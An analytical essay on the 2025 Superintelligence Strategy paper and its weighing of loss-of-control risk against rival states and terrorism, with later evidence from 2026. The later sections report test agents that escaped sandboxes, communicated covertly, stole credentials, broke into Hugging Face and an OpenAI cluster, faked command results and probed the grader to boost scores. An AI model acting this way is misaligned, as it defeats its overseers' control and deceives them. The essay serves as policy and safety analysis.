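# Loss of control as one risk among several in the 2025 Superintelligence Strategy

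## What the Superintelligence Strategy proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a policy paper on how governments should prepare for artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability. The paper treats this as a national security problem and draws heavily on Cold War nuclear strategy. It identifies three threats: rival states that use AI to dominate others, terrorists who use it to cause mass harm, and AI systems that escape human control. In response, it proposes three pillars of policy: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

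Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. A copy of the paper's website, mbgsec (2025), has a standard version of 10 pages and an expert version of 32. In *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the Center for AI Safety recommends the expert version to people who work on policy. Hendrycks and colleagues posted that version to the preprint server arXiv on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April. They wrote the paper to change policy as well as to analyse it, and the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety has urged policymakers to act on the paper's recommendations.

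### The three threats

*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that matched a capable professional would not qualify, nor would one that surpassed everyone at mathematics alone. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center, later answered the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), where they reject "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI of roughly human breadth) as too vague a threshold to base a threat on.

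The danger from rival states is partly economic. If AI can do most of the work in an economy, a country's output will depend less on its population and more on its supply of advanced chips. The military danger is graver, because a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could invent weapons faster than others could counter them. Hendrycks and Khoja think this speed matters more than any single invention. Their examples include advanced missile defence, which could blunt nuclear retaliation, and new drones and cyberweapons of great destructive power. Hendrycks and colleagues call the end point a strategic monopoly, meaning a power advantage so large that one state could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers.

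Superintelligence Strategy warns that AI could give terrorists skills they now lack. Few terrorist groups have a competent virologist or a first-rate team of hackers. A widely available model that could do the work of these experts would bring engineered pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure within reach of many more groups, and the paper predicts that defences would often lag behind.

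The remaining threat is loss of control, in which humans no longer have meaningful control over an AI system or over the institutions that depend on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes several ways this could happen, including people gradually handing decisions to machines and fully automated AI research that its overseers cannot steer. Loss of control is the only one of the three threats that can cause harm without hostile intent, and a state that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger its friends as well as its enemies.

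### The three pillars

Superintelligence Strategy proposes deterrence between the great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues coin the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, for a regime in which a state that bids for AI dominance expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from a covert operation that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a datacentre. Rivals would have a motive because they would be in danger whether the builders kept control of their AI or lost it. To keep the regime stable, the paper recommends that states make their escalation ladders clear, so that each knows which steps would follow which provocations. It also recommends building datacentres far from cities, so that an attack on one does not kill large numbers of civilians, and enough transparency for rivals to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

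The authors are not quite consistent about how far MAIM describes the world and how far it is a proposal. The paper's abstract says that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, while the executive summary says more cautiously that the world is "already approaching" such a dynamic. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece published in Time the same week, they expect MAIM to become the default. The difference matters for governments. If the regime already exists, the task is to keep it from breaking down. If it does not, somebody has to establish it, and the transition carries its own risks.

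The nonproliferation proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* are aimed at terrorists and small pariah states, which the paper says threats of sabotage are unlikely to restrain. Because advanced AI depends on specialised chips, the paper proposes that governments monitor chip shipments, keep inventories and have geolocation built into the chips, which would make smuggling easier to detect. It also proposes that developers guard the weights of the most advanced models much as states guard other sensitive information. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so anyone who copies them has the system. Finally, it proposes giving AI companies incentives to build in safeguards that detect and refuse malicious requests, modelled on DNA synthesis firms, which screen orders and decline those for known pathogens.

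Competitiveness covers what a state does to grow stronger through AI. Hendrycks and colleagues' most concrete proposal is to build chip factories at home, because the United States and its allies rely on Taiwan for the most advanced chips, and a Chinese invasion or blockade could cut off the supply. They also want armed forces to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to bring AI carefully into command and control, the system by which commanders direct their forces. Other proposals in this pillar include rules that hold AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf with some independence) to the spirit of existing law, easier immigration for AI scientists, and measures against the political upheaval that rapid automation might cause.

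The intended reader changes from one pillar to the next. Deterrence is a relation between states, and a Chinese strategist could read the argument for it much as an American one would. Superintelligence Strategy describes nonproliferation as in every nation's interest, while much of its competitiveness chapter is advice to Washington. The Time article presents all three pillars as American strategy, and MAIM itself as a framework for keeping a strategic advantage, which is in tension with the paper's claim that no power should dare to reach for a monopoly.

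### The nuclear analogy

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for about four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) followed, in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike, so neither had a reason to strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a bid for superintelligence as something like an attempt to restore that early monopoly, and predicts that rivals would refuse to live under it. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) resembles MAD because in both, a state holds back because it knows it is vulnerable.

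The other pillars also have Cold War precedents. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons chiefly by controlling fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium needed to build a bomb. In Time, the authors call for chips to be handled more like uranium, with close records of every movement, built-in limits on what the most powerful chips may do, and federal agencies able to shut down illicit routes. The parallel has some force, since high-end chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce physical goods that only a few producers can make. It is weaker for model weights, which a thief can copy without anyone noticing. The authors compare weights to state secrets, which is a better match. Competitiveness roughly takes the place of containment, the American policy of checking Soviet power over decades through economic, political and military strength without a direct war.

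The nuclear analogy is weakest on deterrence, and Hendrycks has since loosened it. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and rest their case on features of AI itself. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on preemption, which they liken to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur acts before the rival's project succeeds, and the sabotage itself removes the danger. They conclude that some familiar objections don't apply. For example, retaliating for a nuclear attack requires knowing who launched it, but a state that fears sabotage has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who did it.

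They also claim less for MAIM than admirers of nuclear deterrence claim for MAD, which they credit with helping to prevent nuclear war for most of a century. MAIM only has to hold off the destabilising race "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. This is narrower than the original proposal, or at least than the name suggests.

Others doubt that the Cold War offers any comfort. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a newspaper column of September 2026, thinks the better model is Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. He draws on the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who described brinkmanship as a threat that leaves something to chance. A political scientist writing in Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* raises a different problem. Deterrence requires a target that can be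 hurt and knows it, which is true of states, much less true of terrorists, and uncertain for an AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers this, since MAIM threatens the governments that build a superintelligence, not the AI itself. But the threat works only until the AI escapes, because a state that has already lost control can no longer be deterred from losing it.

### The strategies it rejects

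Hendrycks and colleagues compare their plan with three others under discussion in early 2025. The hands-off strategy would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, so companies could sell chips to any buyer and publish the weights of their best models. Its supporters argue that mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities would slow American firms and help China. Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider the hands-off strategy a serious security policy, because terrorists and rival armies could freely obtain the chips and models. They think a voluntary moratorium, in which developers or states agree to stop, would fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the pause.

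The monopoly strategy gets the most attention, and the idea of MAIM is most directly an argument against it. In late 2024 a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop AI of this power before anyone else. Superintelligence Strategy points out that such a project could hardly stay secret. It would need an enormous concentration of chips and electricity, visible from orbit and open to attack, and China would see from the project's declared purpose that it had to either stop the project or submit to the result. The project would therefore provoke sabotage that ends it, or a wider war. The paper also mentions a gentler variant, an international laboratory that would build advanced AI on behalf of many countries, but notes that policymakers have shown less interest in it.

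The idea of a national race has persisted since the paper was published. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece hostile to the administration, cites the November 2025 executive order that launched the Genesis Mission. In it, the White House described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The mission applies AI to scientific research and is not a crash programme to build superintelligence, so the order is better evidence that the language of monopoly appeals to governments than that any of them has adopted a monopoly strategy.

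Near its end, Superintelligence Strategy has a table that sorts policy options on a range of issues into low, medium and high control, and it recommends the medium option on every issue. The measures in its three pillars show the same preference. Chips would remain on sale, but sellers would know where they went. Armies would adopt AI, but with care in command and control. States would continue building datacentres and expect sabotage only when a project looked like a bid for dominance.

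The middle column appeals to officials who distrust both a moratorium and a free-for-all, but its merits depend on how the outer two are defined. Someone who thinks loss of control is far more likely than Superintelligence Strategy does could accept the whole table and still prefer the next column over on several rows. Moderation is also a better guide when the threats are similar in size and each measure has to work against all of them. Domestic chip factories protect the chip supply from a war over Taiwan, but they also add to the computing power that somebody might use to build an AI nobody can control.

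In 2026, people who build AI systems openly disagreed about how much weight to give loss of control. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reported in September that the heads of three rival American laboratories, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, had all called for a slowdown because they feared the pace might end in accidental human extinction. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Christiano is a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency. Figures like his are judgements, and many informed people think they are much too high. If they are roughly right, and loss of control is the dominant risk, the one that should decide policy whenever measures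 against different risks conflict, would deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness still make sense?

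## How the paper describes loss of control and how much weight it gives it

Whether the three pillars hold up under a high estimate of loss-of-control risk depends partly on what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by the term. They ask whether humans keep meaningful control, and thezvi stresses the word "meaningful" in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a long blog commentary on the paper. People who hold formal authority over a system but cannot exercise it in practice have already lost control. A government could lose control in this way while keeping every legal power to switch off its AI systems.

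Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes to loss of control. A society can lose control structurally, by handing over decisions to AI that it cannot take back. Someone can deliberately release a dangerous AI. Developers can also lose control by accident, when research moves faster than they can follow. Because the causes differ, a measure that blocks one route may do little to block another.

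### Erosion of control

On the structural route, people lose control step by step without anyone deciding to give it up. A company hands a job to AI because AI does it faster and more cheaply than its staff, and a competitor that switched first would undercut it. Armies and governments feel the same pressure from their rivals. Each step makes sense for whoever takes it, and early on each could be undone.

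Dependence then becomes self-reinforcing. Decisions become more complex as AIs take on more of them, so people need other AIs to explain them and become less able to check the work themselves. Eventually infrastructure and markets rely on AI so heavily that removing it would risk collapse. People could still turn the systems off in principle, but no government would accept the consequences.

In his commentary, thezvi likens this erosion of control to gradual disempowerment, a term from AI safety research for humans losing influence bit by bit as institutions stop needing them. A commenter on the post compared AI with electricity, because we know how to turn it off but doing so would kill a great many people. The comparison supports the claim that dependence can be irreversible, but not that it is catastrophic. Few people would call dependence on a power grid a catastrophe, since a grid has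 no aims and its engineers understand it. Erosion is dangerous only if the AIs that people come to depend on act against human interests, or in ways that humans can no longer judge.

Another reader doubted that this would happen soon. He thought that delegating to an AI of roughly human ability was much like delegating to a subordinate, with the trust problems managers have always had. In his view, people would end up rubber-stamping decisions they could not follow only if the AI were as far above humans as humans are above dogs, and with such an AI loss of control was "baked in". This is a fair objection to the early part of the story, but it is weaker for a large organisation staffed mostly by AIs, where people might understand each decision but not the decisions as a whole.

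### Unleashed agents

One person could cause a loss of control intentionally by setting loose a capable AI without safeguards, which the paper calls an unleashed agent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an early attempt from 2023, when somebody built ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause as much harm as possible. It achieved nothing, which they attribute to its lack of ability.

Superintelligence Strategy models a more capable agent on North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. An agent could use the same methods to fund itself. It could copy itself to datacentres in many places, spend stolen money on larger projects, and break into cameras and private messages to blackmail anyone who got in its way. No single shutdown would then be enough to stop it. thezvi adds that once the agent had begun to gather resources and replicate, undoing the damage might carry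 economic costs that nobody would accept.

This route overlaps with terrorism. A terrorist who asks an AI for help with a pathogen still directs the attack, but someone who releases an autonomous agent starts a process that continues even if they are arrested or change their mind. Some who do this may not be terrorists in the usual sense. According to thezvi, some would do it out of foolishness and others because they would welcome the result.

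Better methods for making AIs obey their users would not prevent loss of control by this route, since the agent would be doing what its user wanted. Keeping very capable models away from people who would remove the safeguards might prevent it. But a single failure could be enough to cause it, so this approach would have to meet a harder standard than most efforts against proliferation.

### Intelligence recursion

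Hendrycks and colleagues focus most on the accidental route. They define an intelligence recursion as fully autonomous AI research, in which a population of AIs designs its successors and humans no longer take part. They distinguish this from present practice, where AI assists human researchers. They cite earlier versions of the idea from Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities would soon surpass us, and the statistician I. J. Good, who later called a machine's repeated redesign of itself an "intelligence explosion".

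Superintelligence Strategy describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Its developers make 10,000 copies, which, taken at face value, do as much work in a year as a million human researchers (10,000 × 100). Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that progress would speed up by a much smaller factor of ten, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

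Hendrycks used a similar example in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), a podcast interview for the national security publication Lawfare, where he guessed that OpenAI had about 200 researchers. A million would be a 5,000-fold increase in labour. If research speed rose as some fixed power of labour, a tenfold gain would put that power at about 0.27. That is a steep rate of diminishing returns, so the tenfold estimate seems cautious. Returns could be expected to diminish because experiments take time and many copies would pursue the same ideas. A sceptic could still doubt the factor of ten, because copying a researcher does not create more chips to run experiments on, and the copies themselves occupy chips that experiments could have used.

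The tenfold speedup matters most for supervision, because a safety review held every three months would have to cover two and a half years' worth of progress on systems that kept changing during the review. Hendrycks and colleagues add that if the cycle ran fast enough and did not soon level off, it could become an intelligence explosion, and the resulting AI might be as hard for us to contain as an adult would be for a group of three-year-olds. They cite the remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

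*Superintelligence Strategy* makes its strongest claims about a full-throttle recursion. It calls loss of control in that case "highly likely and the default" and warns that there may be only one chance to get the recursion right, because nobody could go back to a safer version afterward. Most engineering improves through failures that people survive and learn from, but a recursion might not allow such failures.

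The first claim is conditional. The overall chance of losing control in this way is the chance that somebody runs a full-throttle recursion, multiplied by the chance that they then lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues put the second figure high without giving a number, and deterrence is meant to lower the first. If the second figure were 80 percent, for example, lowering the first from 70 percent to 10 percent would reduce the overall risk from 56 percent to 8 percent. They also expect deterrence to become the default between great powers. They therefore think states will probably stop a reckless recursion, but that its builders will probably lose control if states do not. A reader who agrees about the builders but doubts that states will intervene will be far more alarmed than Hendrycks and colleagues are.

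The claim is also worded more strongly than its support justifies. It rests on the speed of the process, on analogies such as the three-year-olds, and on the opinions of leading researchers. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the three most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think we might lose control of such a process. "Might" is much weaker than "highly likely". None of this is an estimate, and it's hard to see how anyone could have made a good one in March 2025, when there was no recursion to study.

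Hendrycks and colleagues describe controlling a recursion as a process that has to keep adapting, since each generation of AIs may bring new problems. They do not think one clever piece of research would be enough. This fits the paper's recurring distinction between tame problems, which have solutions, and wicked problems, which keep changing and never reach a final answer. Their chart of the two kinds lists getting current AIs to follow instructions as the tame part of loss of control. thezvi comments that present methods for doing this will not scale to superintelligence.

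*Superintelligence Strategy* objects to a fast intelligence recursion driven by rivalry, but it does not permanently rule out a slow, supervised one. If humanity chooses to attempt one, it should happen, according to the paper, "in a controlled environment with extensive preparation and oversight", without competitive pressure that leads people to accept high risks. The paper lists safeguards for such an attempt, though thezvi doubts that they would be enough.

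### Compton's threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that competition would lead governments to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. They recall the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists had worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton proposed that the test go ahead only if the chance of this was below three in a million.

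Even the smallest double-digit risk, 10 percent, is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Several states might also take the gamble, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to a global game of Russian roulette. If two powers each ran an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19 percent, and with three powers, 27 percent.

Such a gamble can be rational for a government, which is part of why the warning is plausible. Suppose leaders consider subjugation by a rival half as bad as the death of everyone, and believe that holding back makes subjugation 40 percentage points more likely. They would then accept a risk of up to 20 percent (0.5 × 0.4) that everyone dies. On most moral views they would be wrong to do so, because the dead would include billions of people with no stake in which power wins. Hendrycks and colleagues rank omnicide, the killing of everyone,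 as the worst in their diagram of possible outcomes.

Compton's limit of three in a million is harder to apply to AI than to the bomb. Physicists could use known reaction rates to calculate whether a fireball would set the air alight, and could build in a safety margin. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a recursion, so a government that adopted the limit could not show that any fast recursion met it. In practice, the limit would work as a ban on fast recursions until somebody learned how to measure the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues want leaders to insist on a tolerance near zero, which comes close to the same conclusion.

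It is odd, then, that a paper with this view of the gamble treats loss of control as one threat among three. This is partly because its account of loss of control already includes the other two. thezvi spells out the connection, saying that strategic competition increases the risk of both terrorism and loss of control, because a state or company whose rivals are deploying superintelligence may have to deploy it too or lose. On this view, someone could regard loss of control as the worst outcome and still think that preventing it mostly means managing the rivalry that causes it. thezvi also points out that both companies and nations face this pressure, which matters because the plan's main threat is aimed at governments.

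### How the weighing is done

Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how likely each of the three threats is, or rank them. In the interview with Frazier, Hendrycks put the chance of a catastrophe, or of things ending "extremely poorly for all of us", at about 50-50, down from about 80 percent some years earlier. He stressed that the figure was very uncertain and could change within months. It covers everything that might go wrong, so it doesn't show how much of the danger he attributes to loss of control.

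The paper comes closest to weighing loss of control in a table that matches threats to responses, where it divides the risk among all three pillars of its strategy. Deterrence addresses an intelligence recursion, since a state that fears sabotage has a reason not to start one. Nonproliferation addresses unleashed agents, on the reasoning that people who cannot get a dangerous AI cannot release it. Competitiveness addresses the erosion of control.

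The first two assignments make sense. The third seems strange, because competition drives erosion in the paper's own account. But competitiveness is a broad pillar, and parts of it could help. Legal duties for AI agents could keep their conduct within bounds that courts enforce, and better decision-making in government could help people notice what control they were giving up. Chip factories and AI-enabled weapons do not help with erosion and might speed it up. The net effect depends on which parts a government adopts, and the parts that add to its power are likely to be the most popular.

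An appendix proposes metrics for tracking the strategy and puts the recursion under nonproliferation, although the table assigns it to deterrence. This is probably because the paper discusses how to control a recursion in its nonproliferation chapter, in a section on the security of AI systems. Technical control of an AI and the deterrent threat of a cyberattack on a datacentre are very different jobs for different agencies, and an official who used the appendix as a checklist could track the first and lose sight of the second.

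The paper gives no metric for erosion. This is a bigger gap than the misfiling, because erosion is the only route slow enough for measurement to help. A recursion might be over within a year, whereas erosion would happen over many years through decisions that each looked harmless. Without some way of tracking it, nobody could say when it had gone too far. A government could, for example, count the functions it could still perform for a month without AI, or measure the share of automated decisions that a human could explain and reverse.

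Because the threat is divided this way, loss of control has no pillar of its own. Each route to it is assigned to a response that also serves another purpose: restraining rivals, denying weapons to terrorists, or building national strength. This is efficient, since a government can act on all three without first agreeing about how likely an AI is to escape. But when those purposes conflict with keeping control, no part of the plan is designed to put control first.

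### What different audiences heard

Outside the full paper, the authors barely mention the three routes. In their Time article for the general public, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention loss of control in a single clause, writing that the United States would be in existential danger if Beijing came close to superintelligence, "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control". The rest of the article is about rivalry, chips and Taiwan. Someone who read only the article would learn that Chinese success is a danger but would see little sign that an American project could also lose control, although the same logic applies.

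The Center for AI Safety's newsletter summary of the paper gave equal space to the danger from a state that keeps control and the danger from one that loses it, but did not explain how the loss would happen. When the Center's advocacy arm recommended the paper to policymakers, it began with the global balance of power. The Center's own description of the analysis mentioned the difficulty of controlling autonomous AI last.

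Hendrycks's interview with Frazier is more balanced. He explained the recursion, named researchers who fear losing control of it, and then discussed how a state that kept control could use the result against others. He said that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would risk hastening "humanity's demise" as well as that of other states. But his examples of how such a system could be destabilising were mostly military breakthroughs, such as better missile defence or sensors that could locate hidden submarines.

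When Hendrycks introduced the paper to AI safety researchers, he added commentary on guarding model weights against terrorists, tracking chips, the superweapons that a controlled superintelligence might produce, and the flaws of a national crash programme. He mentioned loss of control only in the summary he reproduced and in a passing remark that rivals would feel threatened whether or not the system was under control. He may have thought that this audience needed no persuading about it. They were more likely to doubt that generals and diplomats would act, and superweapons give those officials a reason to.

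### A judgement of size or a way to recruit states

Superintelligence Strategy divides loss of control among its pillars, perhaps because the authors think it is about as large as the other two risks and deserves a similar share of attention. They may instead think it is larger, but have written a strategy to appeal to governments that care more about rivals than about runaway machines.

The paper's layout supports the first reading. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents loss of control as one of three threats, doesn't suggest that it should override the others, and recommends a middle course on every policy it considers. Writers who thought loss of control was the dominant risk would probably have expressed more reservations about military use of AI. The views of Schmidt and Wang also support this reading. Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?* describes them as "vocal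 China hawks" with a good deal of influence in Washington, and nothing suggests that their concern about China is insincere.

The central argument, on the other hand, gives rivals two separate things to fear, which a passage quoted by Transformer describes as "an enduring imbalance or omnicide". Leaders who think AI takeover is science fiction can accept the argument on the basis of the first fear alone. This structure would suit an effort to bring such leaders into a regime that also prevents a reckless recursion.

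Hendrycks told Frazier that most of the reduction in risk would come from relations between the United States, China and Russia, and that competition constrains AI companies so much that their safety efforts hardly matter. He advised people who want change to press their governments instead. He also said that part of the paper's purpose was to have a strategy "lying around" when officials began to take AI seriously. Someone with these views would naturally write for officials, in terms they already use, whatever he thought of the relative size of the risks.

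Readers seem to have taken from the paper what suited them. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over the proposal, restates its premise as great powers fearing for their survival if a rival gets superintelligence first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers loss of control the main danger. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) begins with a 2023 proposal by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international moratorium and a willingness to destroy any datacentre that broke it. MIRI sees the sabotage regime as another way to get states to hold back dangerous AI development. Yudkowsky's proposal needs leaders who fear AI itself, whereas the regime that Hendrycks and colleagues describe can also work through fear of rival states.

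The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 51* presents an article that makes the case against a race in the opposite order from *Superintelligence Strategy*. Corin Katzke, whom the paper thanks for work on its draft, and Gideon Futerman argue that a race would undermine American security because superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would act without human operators, and so could escape the control of the state that built it. Loss of control is their first reason not to race, and they bring in the balance of power as something a race would fail to secure. Since someone so close to the paper put loss of control first, the paper's even treatment of the risks is less likely to simply reflect what everyone involved believed.

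The evidence does not settle the three authors' private estimates, which may differ. The text best fits a third explanation, that they sorted the routes to loss of control by which policy tool could address each one. Hendrycks reasoned this way when Frazier suggested that any superhuman capability might provoke sabotage. He replied that it would depend on the capability. Skill at making bioweapons would mostly help terrorists, so superpowers have reason to cooperate in keeping it from them, while the ability to find submarines would threaten a rival directly and might invite an attack. Sorting by tool helps a government choose which one to use for each problem, but not how much to give up when the tools work against each other. A government that relied on competitiveness to deal with erosion would face that choice almost at once.

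## Evidence since 2025 on loss of control and the competing risks

In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues had little evidence on loss of control beyond the failed ChaosGPT and a thought experiment about recursion. By November 2026 there was more evidence on agents like ChaosGPT and on recursion, and some new evidence on terrorism and rivalry between states.

### What it means for a risk to dominate

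People who call loss of control the dominant risk may mean that it has the largest expected harm (probability times severity), that it will arrive earliest, or that it should decide policy when a measure against one risk makes another worse. The third sense matters for the three pillars, but people usually argue for it by citing expected harm or timing, so the senses are easy to confuse.

Judging expected harm requires estimates of probability and some idea of the worst case. Incidents and measures of research speed are more useful for judging timing. An early risk need not be large, but it deserves attention now because work on later risks can wait. Setting priorities also requires evidence of how much a particular intervention changes each risk, which is rarer.

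Suppose a government puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10 percent and the chance of a catastrophic terrorist attack at 2 percent, and thinks the two outcomes equally bad. It should still fund screening of DNA orders, because screening lowers the risk of an attack without changing the risk of losing control. The ranking of the risks matters only when a measure lowers one and raises the other, and even then the sizes of the changes matter more than the sizes of the risks. A crash programme in military AI that cut the chance of defeat by 4 percentage points and raised the chance of losing control by 1 point would be worthwhile only if defeat were more than a quarter as bad as losing control.

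### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI described the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two of its staff and a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

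The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. An agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store called Artifactory. OpenAI also ran the test with weaker safeguards than its products have, to find out what the models could do. METR estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks had no solution, and OpenAI says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

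Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory and began leaving messages there as folder names. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of the assignments. Others recruited agents with little budget left to run experiments that would likely wreck the recruits' own runs. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords and keys exposed on the internet, and the next day agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 took part in the attack, including more than 90 percent of those active on the message board at the time.

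The agents were trying to get a better test score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but some had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the grader would also check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed, and the attack gained them nothing. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked command results, all of them small trials. In every case METR saw, the agents' written reasoning about tampering concerned the automated grader, not human overseers.

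This was a loss of control by the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because OpenAI did not have meaningful control over the agents for some days. From 13 to 19 July, they went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell calling such events significant losses of control. It also reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents. The loss was local and temporary, however, because OpenAI could still stop them and began to do so after a security alert on 19 July led it to investigate.

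In this incident, a company switched off protections for a test, and the agents were better at hacking than the sandbox was designed to handle. This does not fit any of the paper's three routes to loss of control very well. Society had not gradually handed anything over to the agents, nobody had set them loose on purpose, and AI research had not outrun its overseers, at least not through a recursion. It is a more ordinary kind of accident than *Superintelligence Strategy* prepares readers for, and could happen at any laboratory that tests capable models.

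The incident is less alarming as evidence about the technology than about the organisation. OpenAI found afterwards that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the ChatGPT product. It also says its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been turned on for this test. This suggests that known methods work reasonably well on present models, but OpenAI had these methods and did not apply them. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

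It is unclear from the reports what the agents would have done with more at stake. In their written reasoning, they often recognised that the attack was out of scope or unethical, but most joined anyway. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. METR's investigators did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to cause more severe harm. They also had to delegate much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that made up about 5 percent of the attackers, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

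Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The comparison is fair for the mechanics, since the agents escaped, coordinated, stole credentials and spread. But the two missing elements are most of what makes a takeover frightening, and people disagree about whether they would appear in more capable agents.

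### Other incidents

Hugging Face was the worst publicly known case, but there are others. METR notes reports that other companies' agents improvised similar message boards. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unwanted behaviour. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Czech news report *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (Centrum.cz), the state alleges that OpenAI's internal investigation had acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits. OpenAI disputes the suit as presented and objects that it singles out one company for an industry-wide problem.

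These counts are a poor guide to severity. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Tens of thousands of episodes may include many that were no more serious. The count also depends on how hard a company looks, so a careful developer may appear more dangerous than a careless one.

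Suspected AI incidents can have ordinary causes. In November, computer failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, and the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

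### How far AI is speeding up AI research

Nobody has shown that a recursion is under way, but companies and evaluators can measure how much faster models improve now that AI helps to build them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold for this acceleration in its safety policy. Progress counts as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would have at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because much else limits progress.

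In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the evidence suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but thought AI had since become important in sustaining the faster trend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to a private version of the report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

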